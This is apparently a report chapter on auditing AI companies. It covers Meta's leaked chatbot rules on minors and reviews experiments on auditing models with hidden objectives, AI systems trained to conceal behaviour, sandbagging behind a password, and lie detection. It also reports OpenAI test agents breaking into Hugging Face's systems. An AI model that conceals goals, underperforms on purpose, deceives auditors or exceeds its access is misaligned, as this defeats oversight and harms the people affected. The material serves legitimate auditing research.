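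According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages about flirting with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said Meta had not enforced those policies consistently. The company had not revised some other passages that Reuters asked about, and declined to release the new version of the document.

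People could find this risk without examining a model because Meta had written down its decision and several departments had approved it. Someone inspecting a model's weights might have learned that it tended to flirt, but not that Meta had decided to accept this.

It is less clear what Stone meant by "erroneous". The approvers may have read the examples about children and accepted them, or they may have signed a 200-page document without reading every example. Meta would need to change who decides such questions in the first case, and how people review long documents in the second. Dated drafts and reviewers' comments could show which happened, but Meta has not published any.

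### What politicians, regulators and courts did

US Senator Edward Markey asked Meta in his *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots* (2025) to stop minors from using its chatbots and to send him the document by 29 September. That month the Federal Trade Commission ordered Meta and other companies to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children. In October, California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots that includes protections for minors. Meta had meanwhile begun blocking romantic conversations with teenagers, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025).

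More evidence came from a lawsuit that New Mexico's attorney general filed in 2023, before Meta released the chatbots. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), another Reuters report, describes staff emails and messages that the state obtained through discovery, in which parties to a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents. In January 2024 Meta's head of child safety policy objected to letting adults create romantic characters under 18, and its global head of safety agreed. In March an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls but that managers had refused, citing a decision by chief executive Mark Zuckerberg.

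Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents cited in the filing, and those that describe his views are mixed. In one message, an employee reported that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers. According to a meeting summary, he wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed". He may have held both views, which would fit rules that allowed romance but limited sexual content. Stone accused the state of cherry-picking, and the state did choose which messages to cite, but the messages show that safety staff had raised concerns about romantic chatbots and minors by early 2024, when Meta released the product.

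In January 2026, Meta removed teenagers' access to its AI companions until it had built a new version. The six-week New Mexico trial included internal documents and testimony from executives, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Jurors Weigh $2 Billion Fine in New Mexico Kid Safety Trial* (2026). The jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for hiding how much its apps harmed mental health. A judge later added $567 million and ordered Meta to take measures to protect its youngest users, as Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* reports. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for designing addictive products. Both cases concerned social media more broadly, so the verdicts don't establish that the chatbot rules were illegal.

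### Could testers have found the behaviour?

In April 2025, four months before the Reuters report, the Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual roleplay with users of all ages and included sexualised underage characters. Two weeks after the Reuters report, Common Sense Media (2025), an American group that advises families on media, published its own tests of Meta AI. It found that the chatbots readily promoted suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, and it recommended that nobody under 18 use them.

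Black-box access was therefore enough to find the harm but not its cause. A chatbot may have had a sexual conversation with a test account registered to a 14-year-old because a filter failed, the model's behavior departed from its training, the tester steered the conversation with unusual prompts, or the company had approved such answers. In the last case, repairing the filter would not solve the problem, because the rule it enforced would still allow those answers.

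The document could also have helped testers choose what to try. They could have turned each example of an acceptable answer into a prompt, and more than 200 pages of rules would contain many examples. Willison (2025), a software developer, called documents like Meta's "some of the best documentation out there" on how chatbots can be expected to behave.

### What Meta told the public

In May and June 2025, a few months before removing the passages, Meta answered 100 questions about its flagship model, Llama 4, for a university-led index of company transparency. The answers are in the *Meta Transparency Report*, published by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models.

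Meta listed child safety as one of three critical risks and wrote that experts had tested the model for it. It also described making the model refuse fewer harmless requests and removing "preachy and overly moralizing language". In response to the index's question about which behaviours it permitted, restricted or prohibited, Meta pointed to Llama Guard, a separate model that screens prompts and answers for 14 categories of hazard. The scorers gave Meta no point for this, partly because it did not explain how it applied Llama Guard to the model's answers. Meta also disclosed no body that reviews models before release and no policy to protect whistleblowers, so it received no points for those either.

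Meta earned points for the other three questions in the model behaviour category, so it scored 75% there without disclosing the rules.

These answers may have been true. The people who tested Llama 4 may have taken child safety seriously, and the rules governed the chatbots in Meta's own apps, not the model itself. But while anyone could download Llama 4 and study its internals, Meta kept the rules for its own products secret.

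### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

AI companies publish three common kinds of document about what they build: datasheets, model cards and system cards. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018, taking the idea from the sheets that accompany electronic components. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, intending them to be a page or two long. System cards came later and have no agreed template.

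| Document | What it records | Who it is mainly for |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Why and how someone made a dataset, what it contains, how they cleaned and labelled it, and suitable uses | People deciding whether to use the data |
| Model card | A model's intended and unsuitable uses, its training and test data, and how well it works for different groups | Developers deciding whether to build on the model |
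| System card | The risks of a released model or product, the tests its developer ran and the safeguards it added | Customers, researchers, regulators and the public |

All three can help catch certain problems. The datasheet for Smart Check's training data could have shown that more than half of the past cases were "investigation-worthy". A model card for a sepsis alarm could have included the alarm's error rate for infants on a particular ventilator.

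None of these documents routinely covers who decided what a chatbot may say to a 13-year-old, who objected, or why managers rejected parental controls. A datasheet comes closest, because a full answer about labelling could include the instructions given to the people who rated the chatbot's answers, and Meta's rules were partly instructions of that kind.

Meta volunteered more about its decision to release a later model than it had in the Llama 4 answers. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* describes the process that led to the release and the company's assessments of chemical and biological, cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks. But explaining why a company released a model does not necessarily explain which conversations it chose to allow.

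### An audit that keeps a record of decisions

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Andrew Smart and colleagues, proposes an internal audit that would record such choices before launch. The auditors work for the company but outside the team that builds the product, so they can read its documents and question its staff. The last column of the table applies each stage to Meta's chatbots as an illustration.

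| Stage | What the auditors do | Documents it leaves | What it might have found at Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Compare the planned use with the company's principles and ask whom it could harm | Ethical review of the use, social impact assessment | Teenagers would use romantic companions |
| Mapping | Identify who is involved and interview them | Map of the people involved, interview records, an FMEA like the one for the image generator | Child-safety staff objected |
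| Artifact collection | List the documents the product team must supply and gather them | Checklist, datasheets, model cards | The rules conflicted with Meta's stated policies |
| Testing | Try to make the product fail, and rate the likelihood and severity of each risk | Test results, ethical risk chart | Chatbots flirted with accounts registered to children |
| Reflection | Weigh the results against the principles and recommend fixes or no launch | Plan for fixes, design history file, summary report | Who accepted the remaining risk, and why |

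The design history file comes from the medical device industry. It collects dated documents from every stage so that someone can later trace how the company reached a decision. If Meta had kept one, investigators could check whether its chief ethicist saw the examples about children before approving the rules.

Raji and colleagues illustrated the audit with imaginary products, so their paper doesn't show how well it works in a real company. They also acknowledge that internal auditors may share their employer's interests. Meta already had a review involving lawyers, policy staff and an ethicist, and its child-safety staff had objected, so an audit might have found nothing that Meta's employees didn't know. Its main benefit would have been to make managers answer the objections in writing, but this would not have forced them to change the product.

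### How much companies disclose now

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, including Meta, on 100 yes-or-no questions. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many uses. Of the questions, 34 cover what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use.

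Seven companies, including Meta, wrote their own answers. The researchers compiled answers for the other six from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 89.4% of them. The companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

| Company | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
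| Writer | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| Amazon | 39 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| Meta | about 31 |
| Midjourney | 14 |
| xAI | 14 |
| Average of all 13 | 40.69 |

(In one passage, the paper gives 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, but 46 and 31 fit its averages better.)

Companies disclosed most about safeguards for people who build on or use their models (75% of the possible points), acceptable uses (69%) and how they release models (69%). They disclosed least about the properties of their training data (15%) and how people use their models (25%). An outsider can therefore usually find out what a company forbids its users to do but not how often they do it. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities when they released them, but only four published tests of the risks.

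The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, which Wan and colleagues describe as a deterioration. Part of the fall probably comes from a harder test, because 55 of the 100 questions were new and only nine were unchanged. The mix of companies also changed, and fewer of them wrote their own reports. But some companies did withdraw information. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the energy used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not.

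A high score means that a company discloses a lot, not that it behaves well. A company can earn the point for oversight by stating that it has no oversight body. Meta could probably have earned the point for permitted and prohibited behaviours by publishing its chatbot rules unchanged. The public anger that came in August would then have come earlier, perhaps before the chatbots had spoken to as many children.

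### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models, its term for foundation models, to document them since August 2025. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation on the model's design, training and testing, and give it to regulators on request
- give companies that build on the model the information they need about its abilities and limits
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
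- publish a summary of the data used to train the model.

Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation in the first two items unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk under the Act. Providers of models that count as a systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

A voluntary code of practice, written by 13 independent experts, sets out one way to comply. Its transparency chapter includes a standard form for the technical documentation. The code encourages companies to consider publishing some of this information but cannot require it. When Wan and colleagues finished their index, seven of the 13 companies had signed the whole code and xAI had signed part of it. Meta had not signed but still had to comply with the Act. The signatories scored 11.2 points higher on average than the others, but the code was too recent to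 explain the difference.

These duties would probably not have made Meta's rules public. Of the documents listed, the Act requires a provider to publish only the summary of training data. A regulator that requested the technical documentation might have learned of the rules if Meta had described them as part of the model's training. But the duties concern the model, and Meta could argue that the rules were for its chatbots. The code's safety chapter also concentrates on systemic risks, and the four that every signatory must assess are cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Commission could not fine providers before August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how strictly it will read the documents.

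### Checking documents against practice

A sceptic might object that documents describe what a company intends, or what it wants others to think it intends. Staff can fill in a model card after making every decision, or write a careful policy that nobody applies. A company that expects auditors to read its records also has a reason to make them look good.

That objection is strongest for documents that make the company look good. Meta had no obvious reason to invent rules that would embarrass it, so the leaked document is better evidence of what managers had accepted than the model card's statement on child safety is. It is still weak evidence of how often the chatbots behaved as the rules allowed. By their own text, the rules did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" answers, and contractors may have applied them strictly, loosely or not at all.

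To find out what happened, an investigator could draw a random sample of logged conversations from accounts registered to minors and count those that broke the published policy. The sample needs to be large. If one conversation in 1,000 is sexual, a sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including one, while a sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance. The sample would also miss children who had given a false age, and reading any of these conversations would require strong privacy protection.

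Outsiders can test a chatbot without the company's records. A tester could try each example from the rules on several accounts that differ only in registered age, then repeat the test after the company announces a change. If the chatbot still flirts with a 14-year-old's account, the change has not worked. A company's own tests can be just as revealing if a court or reporter obtains them. Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) concerns a product that outsiders could not have tested because Meta had not released it.

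Testimony can explain the documents, because lawyers can ask an executive under oath who requested a rule and what "Mark decision" meant, then compare the answers with dated messages. Independent experts can help a jury judge technical evidence. Damon McCoy, a researcher at New York University, provided research evidence in the New Mexico case, according to the NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *EVIDENCE FROM CCS RESEARCH CENTER IMPACTS LANDMARK RULING* (2026).

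Whistleblowers can supply documents that a company would not publish, and can describe what people avoided writing down. Arturo Béjar led a user-safety team at Meta until 2015 and returned as a consultant from 2019 to 2021. According to the Albuquerque Journal, he told the New Mexico jury that by 2019 it was hard to have honest conversations about safety and that "addiction" had become "a dirty word". If staff avoid the word, an investigator who searches their emails for it may find little and wrongly conclude that nobody was worried.

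A whistleblower may also have a grievance, remember events wrongly or have seen only part of the company. Béjar left more than two years before Meta released its chatbots, so he couldn't testify first-hand about who approved their rules. Someone who had worked on the chatbots could tell investigators which drafts, messages and test results to request.

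## Experiments on how much access to the model adds

The evidence about Meta's chatbot rules came from documents, messages and testimony, and nobody examined the model to see what that evidence might have missed. Few real cases let us compare what investigators find with and without access to the model, because they rarely get both the model and this kind of evidence for one product, and they never have a complete list of its faults. Researchers have therefore built models with known faults and compared how well auditors with different levels of access find them.

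### Why testing from outside can miss things

Casper and colleagues set out the argument that these experiments test. They object to black-box access mainly because an AI system accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so testers have to guess which ones matter. Triggering a fault proves that it exists, but a test that finds no fault shows only that the chosen inputs didn't trigger one. A backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when the input contains a particular trigger, could go undetected through thousands of ordinary tests.

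Someone who tests a whole product from outside also can't study its filters and model separately, which was the difficulty with the Kumma bear. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain its answers helps little, because language models' explanations tend not to match how they reached their answers.

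An auditor with white-box access can calculate how each small change to an input would alter the output, and use this to build inputs that make the model fail. Some of these inputs look like gibberish, so a human tester is very unlikely to type them. The auditor can also train the model further on a few examples, which sometimes brings back dangerous abilities that the developer tried to remove.

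White-box access may also provide some evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. Chat tests can only show whether it pandered in the conversations tested. If an auditor found that the model's activations did not distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot won't pander.

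The paper makes an equally strong case for outside-the-box access. An auditor who learns that a narrow group of people rated the training answers knows which biases to test for, and one who has read the company's own test results can focus on what the company left out. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse content that others had overlooked. Documents can also show whether developers behaved responsibly once they knew about a risk. Much of this is process evidence, so the paper supports the methods used in the Meta and OpenAI cases as well as inspecting models.

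*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box testing on the grounds that it works on any kind of model and shows how the system would behave in practice, but it leaves open when auditors need more access. Casper and colleagues don't settle that either, since they review research on attacks and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) rather than comparing whole audits. One of their own examples also complicates the argument, because researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights were secret, on models with public weights.

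### A hidden objective and four teams

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic used a game to compare different kinds of access. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring used during training), and to conceal it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams investigating the model found the objective. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only send prompts through the model's programming interface, or API.

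This is weaker evidence for inspecting weights than it first appears, because the teams with access to the weights also had access to the training data, and either might have been enough. Training data is process evidence, which an auditor can search without inspecting the weights. Also, only one team was limited to the API, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky than the others.

People can't replay the game once they know the answer, so Anthropic had AI agents play it many times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search of the training data found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea, but running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

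Anthropic found that interpretability and a search of the training data by meaning were key to its agents winning the game. In one attempt, an agent used interpretability to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed it. Both internals and process evidence mattered for these agents, but the same may not be true of people, because the agents sometimes lost track of long investigations in ways a person wouldn't. Anthropic also developed the agents on the same game it used to test them.

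### Fifty-six models with hidden habits

One model is a narrow basis for conclusions about auditing, so Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included flattering users, encouraging emotional attachment and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers used two methods to instil each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, and made one version for each combination.

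An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. Each time, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts.

The three best tools were all black-box, and each used a second language model to write many varied prompts. One had the audited model continue plain text outside any conversation, which raised success to 58.0%. Another had the model write the user's next message (53.2%), and the third supplied the first words of the model's answer (51.6%).

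Tools that read or changed the model's activations did worse. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. One tool altered the activations to make the model more honest, but the model then often claimed to have faults it didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

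These results show how well one agent used each tool, not how much information the internals contain. In one model, a tool that sorts activations into recognisable topics pointed to competitive programming problems. This was closely related to the model's hidden behaviour, which was cheating on programming tasks by writing code that handled only the test cases. The agent still missed the behaviour, but a better agent or a human expert might have made the connection.

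Some of AuditBench's "black-box" tools also require access that users of AI products may not have. A hospital that uses a chatbot through a vendor's app usually can't make the model continue plain text or write the user's messages, so its access is closer to that of the agent that could only chat with the model. None of the 13 sets of tools included a search of the training data, which was one of the two methods most important to success in the earlier game. AuditBench therefore compares ways of testing a model and provides little information about process evidence.

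The agent reliably found flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion through ordinary chat, because the models showed these behaviours in everyday answers. This may be the most useful result for social risks. ChatGPT's users had found its flattery through ordinary chat too, in April 2025. A behaviour that appears only for certain people is harder to find. One group of models praised everything that Anthropic researchers showed them and treated everyone else normally. Chat rarely exposed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the agent had the models write users' messages, they invented users who worked at Anthropic, which revealed the favouritism.

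### Models that underperform on purpose

Auditors sometimes need to know what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone make a weapon. An ordinary test would fail if the model deliberately scored badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of auditors five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed at full ability but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

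At first the auditors could read transcripts, vary the prompts and use probes, which in this case were small models trained to detect deception from activations. They classified one of the five models correctly. The transcripts misled them because the sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model and the harmless ones looked suspicious. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model but gave false alarms about other models.

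The auditors did somewhat better when they could also train the models. Training on a single correct example from the test restored the sandbagging models' full performance. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. For a regulator worried about a dangerous ability, bringing it out may matter more than deciding whether the model had been hiding it. Bringing it out requires permission to train the model, which black-box access doesn't include.

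One team and five models are too few to estimate how often auditors would fail. The researchers also trained these models to fool the auditors, so the game resembles an audit of a dishonest developer. A model that came to underperform by accident might be easier to catch.

### Access, queries and computing power

Auditors who can't get more access may be able to send more queries or use more computing power instead. Goyal and colleagues tested how far these resources can replace one another. They gave a probe the job of the auditor and varied three things:

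- **Access:** the probe saw only the model's answers, or also the probabilities or raw scores behind them, or also one or more hidden layers. A hidden layer is one of the stages of calculation between a model's input and its output.
- **Data:** the number of queries and answers the probe could use.
- **Computing power:** the size of the probe, measured by the number of values it could adjust in training.

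The researchers trained and tested probes with every combination of the three resources. They then drew level curves, which, like contour lines on a map, join points of equal value, in this case combinations of resources that give equally good audits. If a curve runs from little access and many queries to more access and few queries, an auditor can substitute one for the other, and the curve shows how many queries a given increase in access replaces. If adding queries never moves the auditor to a better curve, extra queries don't help with that task.

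Only a researcher who already has full access and knows the right answers can draw these curves. An auditor in a dispute with a company would have to rely on curves drawn for other models. The scores are minimums, since a better method might score higher with the same resources.

### Estimating a fairness gap

The first task was to measure the gap between a model's approval rates for two groups. If it approves 50% of one group and 40% of the other, the gap is 0.10. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models, with gaps of various sizes, on invented data. The probe estimated the gap from a model's answers to between 4 and 100 queries.

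More access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was reasonably large.

Simple statistics explain why queries matter so much. Suppose an auditor compares 50 people from each group and the model approves about half of each. The standard error of the gap, a measure of how far chance typically moves the estimate, is

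√(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.10

That is as large as the gap in the example. With 5,000 people from each group, the standard error falls to 0.01. Looking inside the model can't help much when its answers already contain what the auditor wants to know. The experiment stopped at 100 queries, and a real auditor who could send thousands would probably gain even less from seeing the internals.

This supports using outcome records to audit hiring, as in New York and Barcelona. But a gap measured on invented queries may differ from the gap among real applicants. Even an accurate measurement doesn't show why the gap exists, as Barcelona's auditor acknowledged.

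### Catching a developer who swaps the answers

In the second task, the developer cheats by returning the model's answer to a different query from the one the auditor sent. For example, if an auditor asked about an applicant a lender's model would reject, the lender might send back the result for a similar applicant the model would accept. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small models and tested whether the probe could distinguish honest answers from swapped ones.

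They scored the probe by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen swapped answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means that the probe rates every swapped answer as more suspicious than every honest one. The share of swaps that the auditor catches depends on how suspicious an answer must look before the auditor acts, so an AUROC of 0.9 does not mean that the auditor catches 90% of them.

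When the probe had only the model's yes-or-no answers, it scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Averaged over all probe sizes and numbers of queries, access to the raw score behind each answer added 0.08. The hidden layer nearest the output then added 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. These gains bring the average to about 0.69, which is well short of reliable. The average includes probes trained on only one query per model, which stayed near chance at every level of access.

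The result identifies a weakness in the case for black-box testing. Answers show how a system behaves only if they are the system's answers to the questions asked. A swapped "yes" looks the same as a genuine one, but the early stages of the calculation still contain traces of the input that produced it.

Some auditors who fear cheating may not need access to hidden layers. An auditor with a copy of the model could run the same queries on it and compare its answers with the developer's. An auditor without a copy could send the queries from an ordinary customer's account, which would expose a developer who cheats only when it knows an auditor is asking. The experiment included neither check.

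Detection also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. Goyal and colleagues first swapped in the most similar input that received the opposite answer. These inputs tended to be borderline cases with raw scores near zero, so the raw score alone detected the swaps almost perfectly. They then made detection harder by choosing substitutes that the model answered with about the same confidence as the original. A more determined developer could also invent the hidden-layer values, though the researchers expect that to be harder than changing a single answer.

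### Telling lies from honest answers

The third task used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each was asked whether simple statements were true, under instructions to answer truthfully or to deceive. A wrong answer counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and normally answered the question correctly. In one example, Llama replied that Bishkek was a traditional Kyrgyz dish, although it normally identified Bishkek as a city. The probe received the question and the answer but not the instructions.

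The table gives average AUROC for the largest probes. A transcript is one question with the model's answer.

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, text only | 3,000 transcripts, text and word probabilities | 100 transcripts, plus one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, plus one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Gemma | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Llama | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
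| Qwen | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On average, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer were slightly better than 3,000 without a hidden layer. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

The number of transcripts that access to a hidden layer could replace varied greatly between models. For Mistral, a probe given one hidden layer and 180 transcripts scored 0.884, while one given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.883, so the hidden layer replaced about 2,800 transcripts. For Gemma, 100 transcripts with a hidden layer were about as good as 3,000 without. For Qwen, 3,000 transcripts without a hidden layer still scored far below 100 with one. A regulator who based an access rule on the Mistral result would therefore set the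 wrong rule for Qwen.

The first column probably understates what an auditor can do with text alone. The probe received only a compressed count of the words in each question and answer, so it couldn't look anything up. An auditor with an encyclopaedia could check that Bishkek is not a dish, and in this dataset a false answer was nearly always a lie. Access to internals would be more useful where the auditor can't check whether an answer is true, or needs to distinguish a lie from a mistake.

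The probes were much worse at detecting kinds of lies they had not been trained on. In the new tests, models denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question, chose a wrong option when the user mentioned building a weapon, or misdescribed their own character. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to detect the instruction to deceive, which can leave traces in the activations even though the probe is not given the instruction itself. Two of the new tests contained no such instruction.

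The fall is a reason to distrust a lie detector trained on one kind of lie, but it doesn't show that black-box access is as good as full access. Full access did better than text alone in all eight combinations of model and new kind of lie for which the paper gives both scores, averaging 0.68 compared with 0.54 for text alone. More access didn't always help, though. When Llama chose wrong options, probes given text and word probabilities scored 0.57, and adding all the hidden layers reduced that to 0.49. Training on more transcripts also tended to make probes with hidden layers slightly worse at recognising new kinds of lies.

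### Which risks need the internals

The table applies these results to questions auditors ask about products. The last row is based on the earlier cases, because none of the experiments tested that question.

| Question | Evidence to seek first | What internals could add |
|---|---|---|
| Does the product treat groups unequally? | Outcome records, or thousands of queries | Little to the measurement, but perhaps a cause |
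| Does it flatter users or encourage attachment? | Ordinary conversations | Clues about behaviour that appears only in rare conditions |
| Is the developer giving the auditor genuine answers? | The same queries from a customer's account | Signs that an answer belongs to another query |
| Is the model lying? | Facts that the auditor can check | Evidence about lies that nobody can check, if the detector works on that kind of lie |
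| Is it hiding a dangerous ability? | Permission to train the model | Warnings, with false alarms |
| Did the company ignore a known risk? | Messages, drafts and interviews | Almost nothing |

Some of these results are more secure than others. The fairness result has a simple statistical explanation, so it should hold for larger models whenever the auditor can get enough representative cases. The result for swapped answers comes from tiny models that took five numbers as input, and nobody has shown how much access to hidden layers would help with a commercial chatbot. The lie detection results come from real language models, but mostly from lies the models were instructed to tell.

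Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules for audits should specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose. Auditors and companies could then negotiate over these terms. For example, a company that refuses to show its hidden layers could offer more queries instead, which would suit an auditor measuring a fairness gap but not one looking for swapped answers.

Goyal and colleagues did not vary access to documents, logs or interviews, although they say that their method could include documentation and logs. The experiments therefore can't show how the value of internal messages compares with that of access to a hidden layer, or that process evidence can replace inspection of the model. To test that, researchers could build a chatbot with several planted faults and keep the records a company would normally produce: training data, test reports, staff messages and minutes of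 the launch decision. Some teams would get the records, some the weights, and some both. Each group would need several teams so that one weak team couldn't decide the result, as may have happened in 2025.

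## Auditing an AI company: access, records and who decides

An auditor can compare a company's records with its model's weights only if the company hands over both. Most AI companies currently decide what outsiders see, for how long, and how much they may publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules that would take many of those decisions away from the companies. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have some stake in more auditing.

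The proposal covers developers of "frontier" systems, meaning general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best. It excludes organisations that only use or resell other companies' systems, so a hospital or job agency would benefit only indirectly.

### Why audit the whole company

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit of a model can still lead to wrong conclusions about the company that made it. A company runs many versions at once, and the one the public uses may behave best. Staff can change a filter or a system prompt the week after the audit. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together, as with the image generator's model and filters. A company can also leave the model's weights poorly protected even if it guards its public product well.

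They therefore want auditors to examine models and products, computing hardware, and governance together. Governance includes who decides on a launch, how staff handle incidents and whether people cut corners. Hardware matters because computing time a company can't account for may have gone into a model nobody mentioned to the auditor.

The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and "emergent social phenomena" such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They would therefore include ChatGPT's flattery and Meta's flirting chatbots. The four categories do not explicitly include discrimination, though an auditor could treat it as unintended behaviour.

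Auditors would judge a company against its own policies, the law and good practice in the industry. The last two are essential. Meta's rules before August 2025 allowed a chatbot to flirt with a child, so an auditor who checked only whether Meta followed its own policy would have found no violation.

### Four levels of assurance

The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much readers can rely on an audit's conclusions. It gives its own loose estimates of the costs.

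| Level | Time and cost | Access to models and products | Access to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off; word probabilities; the model's written reasoning | Organisation chart, a few internal documents, written statements, interviews with key staff |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Some internals, samples of training and test logs, versions without safeguards | Decision records, past incidents, some training data, interviews across departments |
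| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Weights and activations of all models, all training data | Any process or decision, all relevant staff, internal messages about safety |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | The same, plus logs that reveal tampering and checks on the hardware | Several independent teams, inspections at short notice, rewards for whistleblowers |

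At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. More skilled testers might still find such evidence. The auditor would also take the company's statements largely at face value and know little about its other systems.

At AAL-4, an auditor could confirm that a company had kept to agreed limits on retraining its models for dangerous purposes, even if the company had tried hard to cheat. No auditor can do this yet. Brundage and colleagues compare such an audit to verifying an arms control treaty. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

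OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its model flatter users, shows how the levels would differ for a social risk. The company could truthfully have told an AAL-1 auditor that the update had passed its tests. An AAL-2 auditor who interviewed the expert testers might well have heard that the model felt slightly off. An AAL-3 auditor could have read the Slack channel about sycophancy.

None of those discoveries requires the weights, but each higher level combines more records with more access to the model. An auditor investigating flattery might want the records of AAL-3 but only the model access of AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues say that access should suit the particular audit, which allows this combination. Experiments by Goyal and colleagues support this flexibility, because the value of access to internals varied greatly with the question.

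The paper's sample conclusions concern cyberattacks, release procedures and undisclosed training, but not dependence or self-harm. An auditor could establish that a company had trained no secret models and still need a trial with users to find out whether its chatbot makes people lonelier.

### Six days at OpenAI

A real review in 2026 had much narrower terms. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, another research organisation, to investigate. They published their findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026).

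The main terms, most of which Goyal and colleagues list, were:

- Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. The original plan was two days, and OpenAI invited them back twice.
- They could address only seven questions, agreed in advance.
- They could not send queries to the main model involved. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.
- OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report.

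Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, adds in a summary that they took no payment and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity, including their written reasoning. According to METR's statement on redactions, which the blog beSpacific (2026) reposted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report says so.

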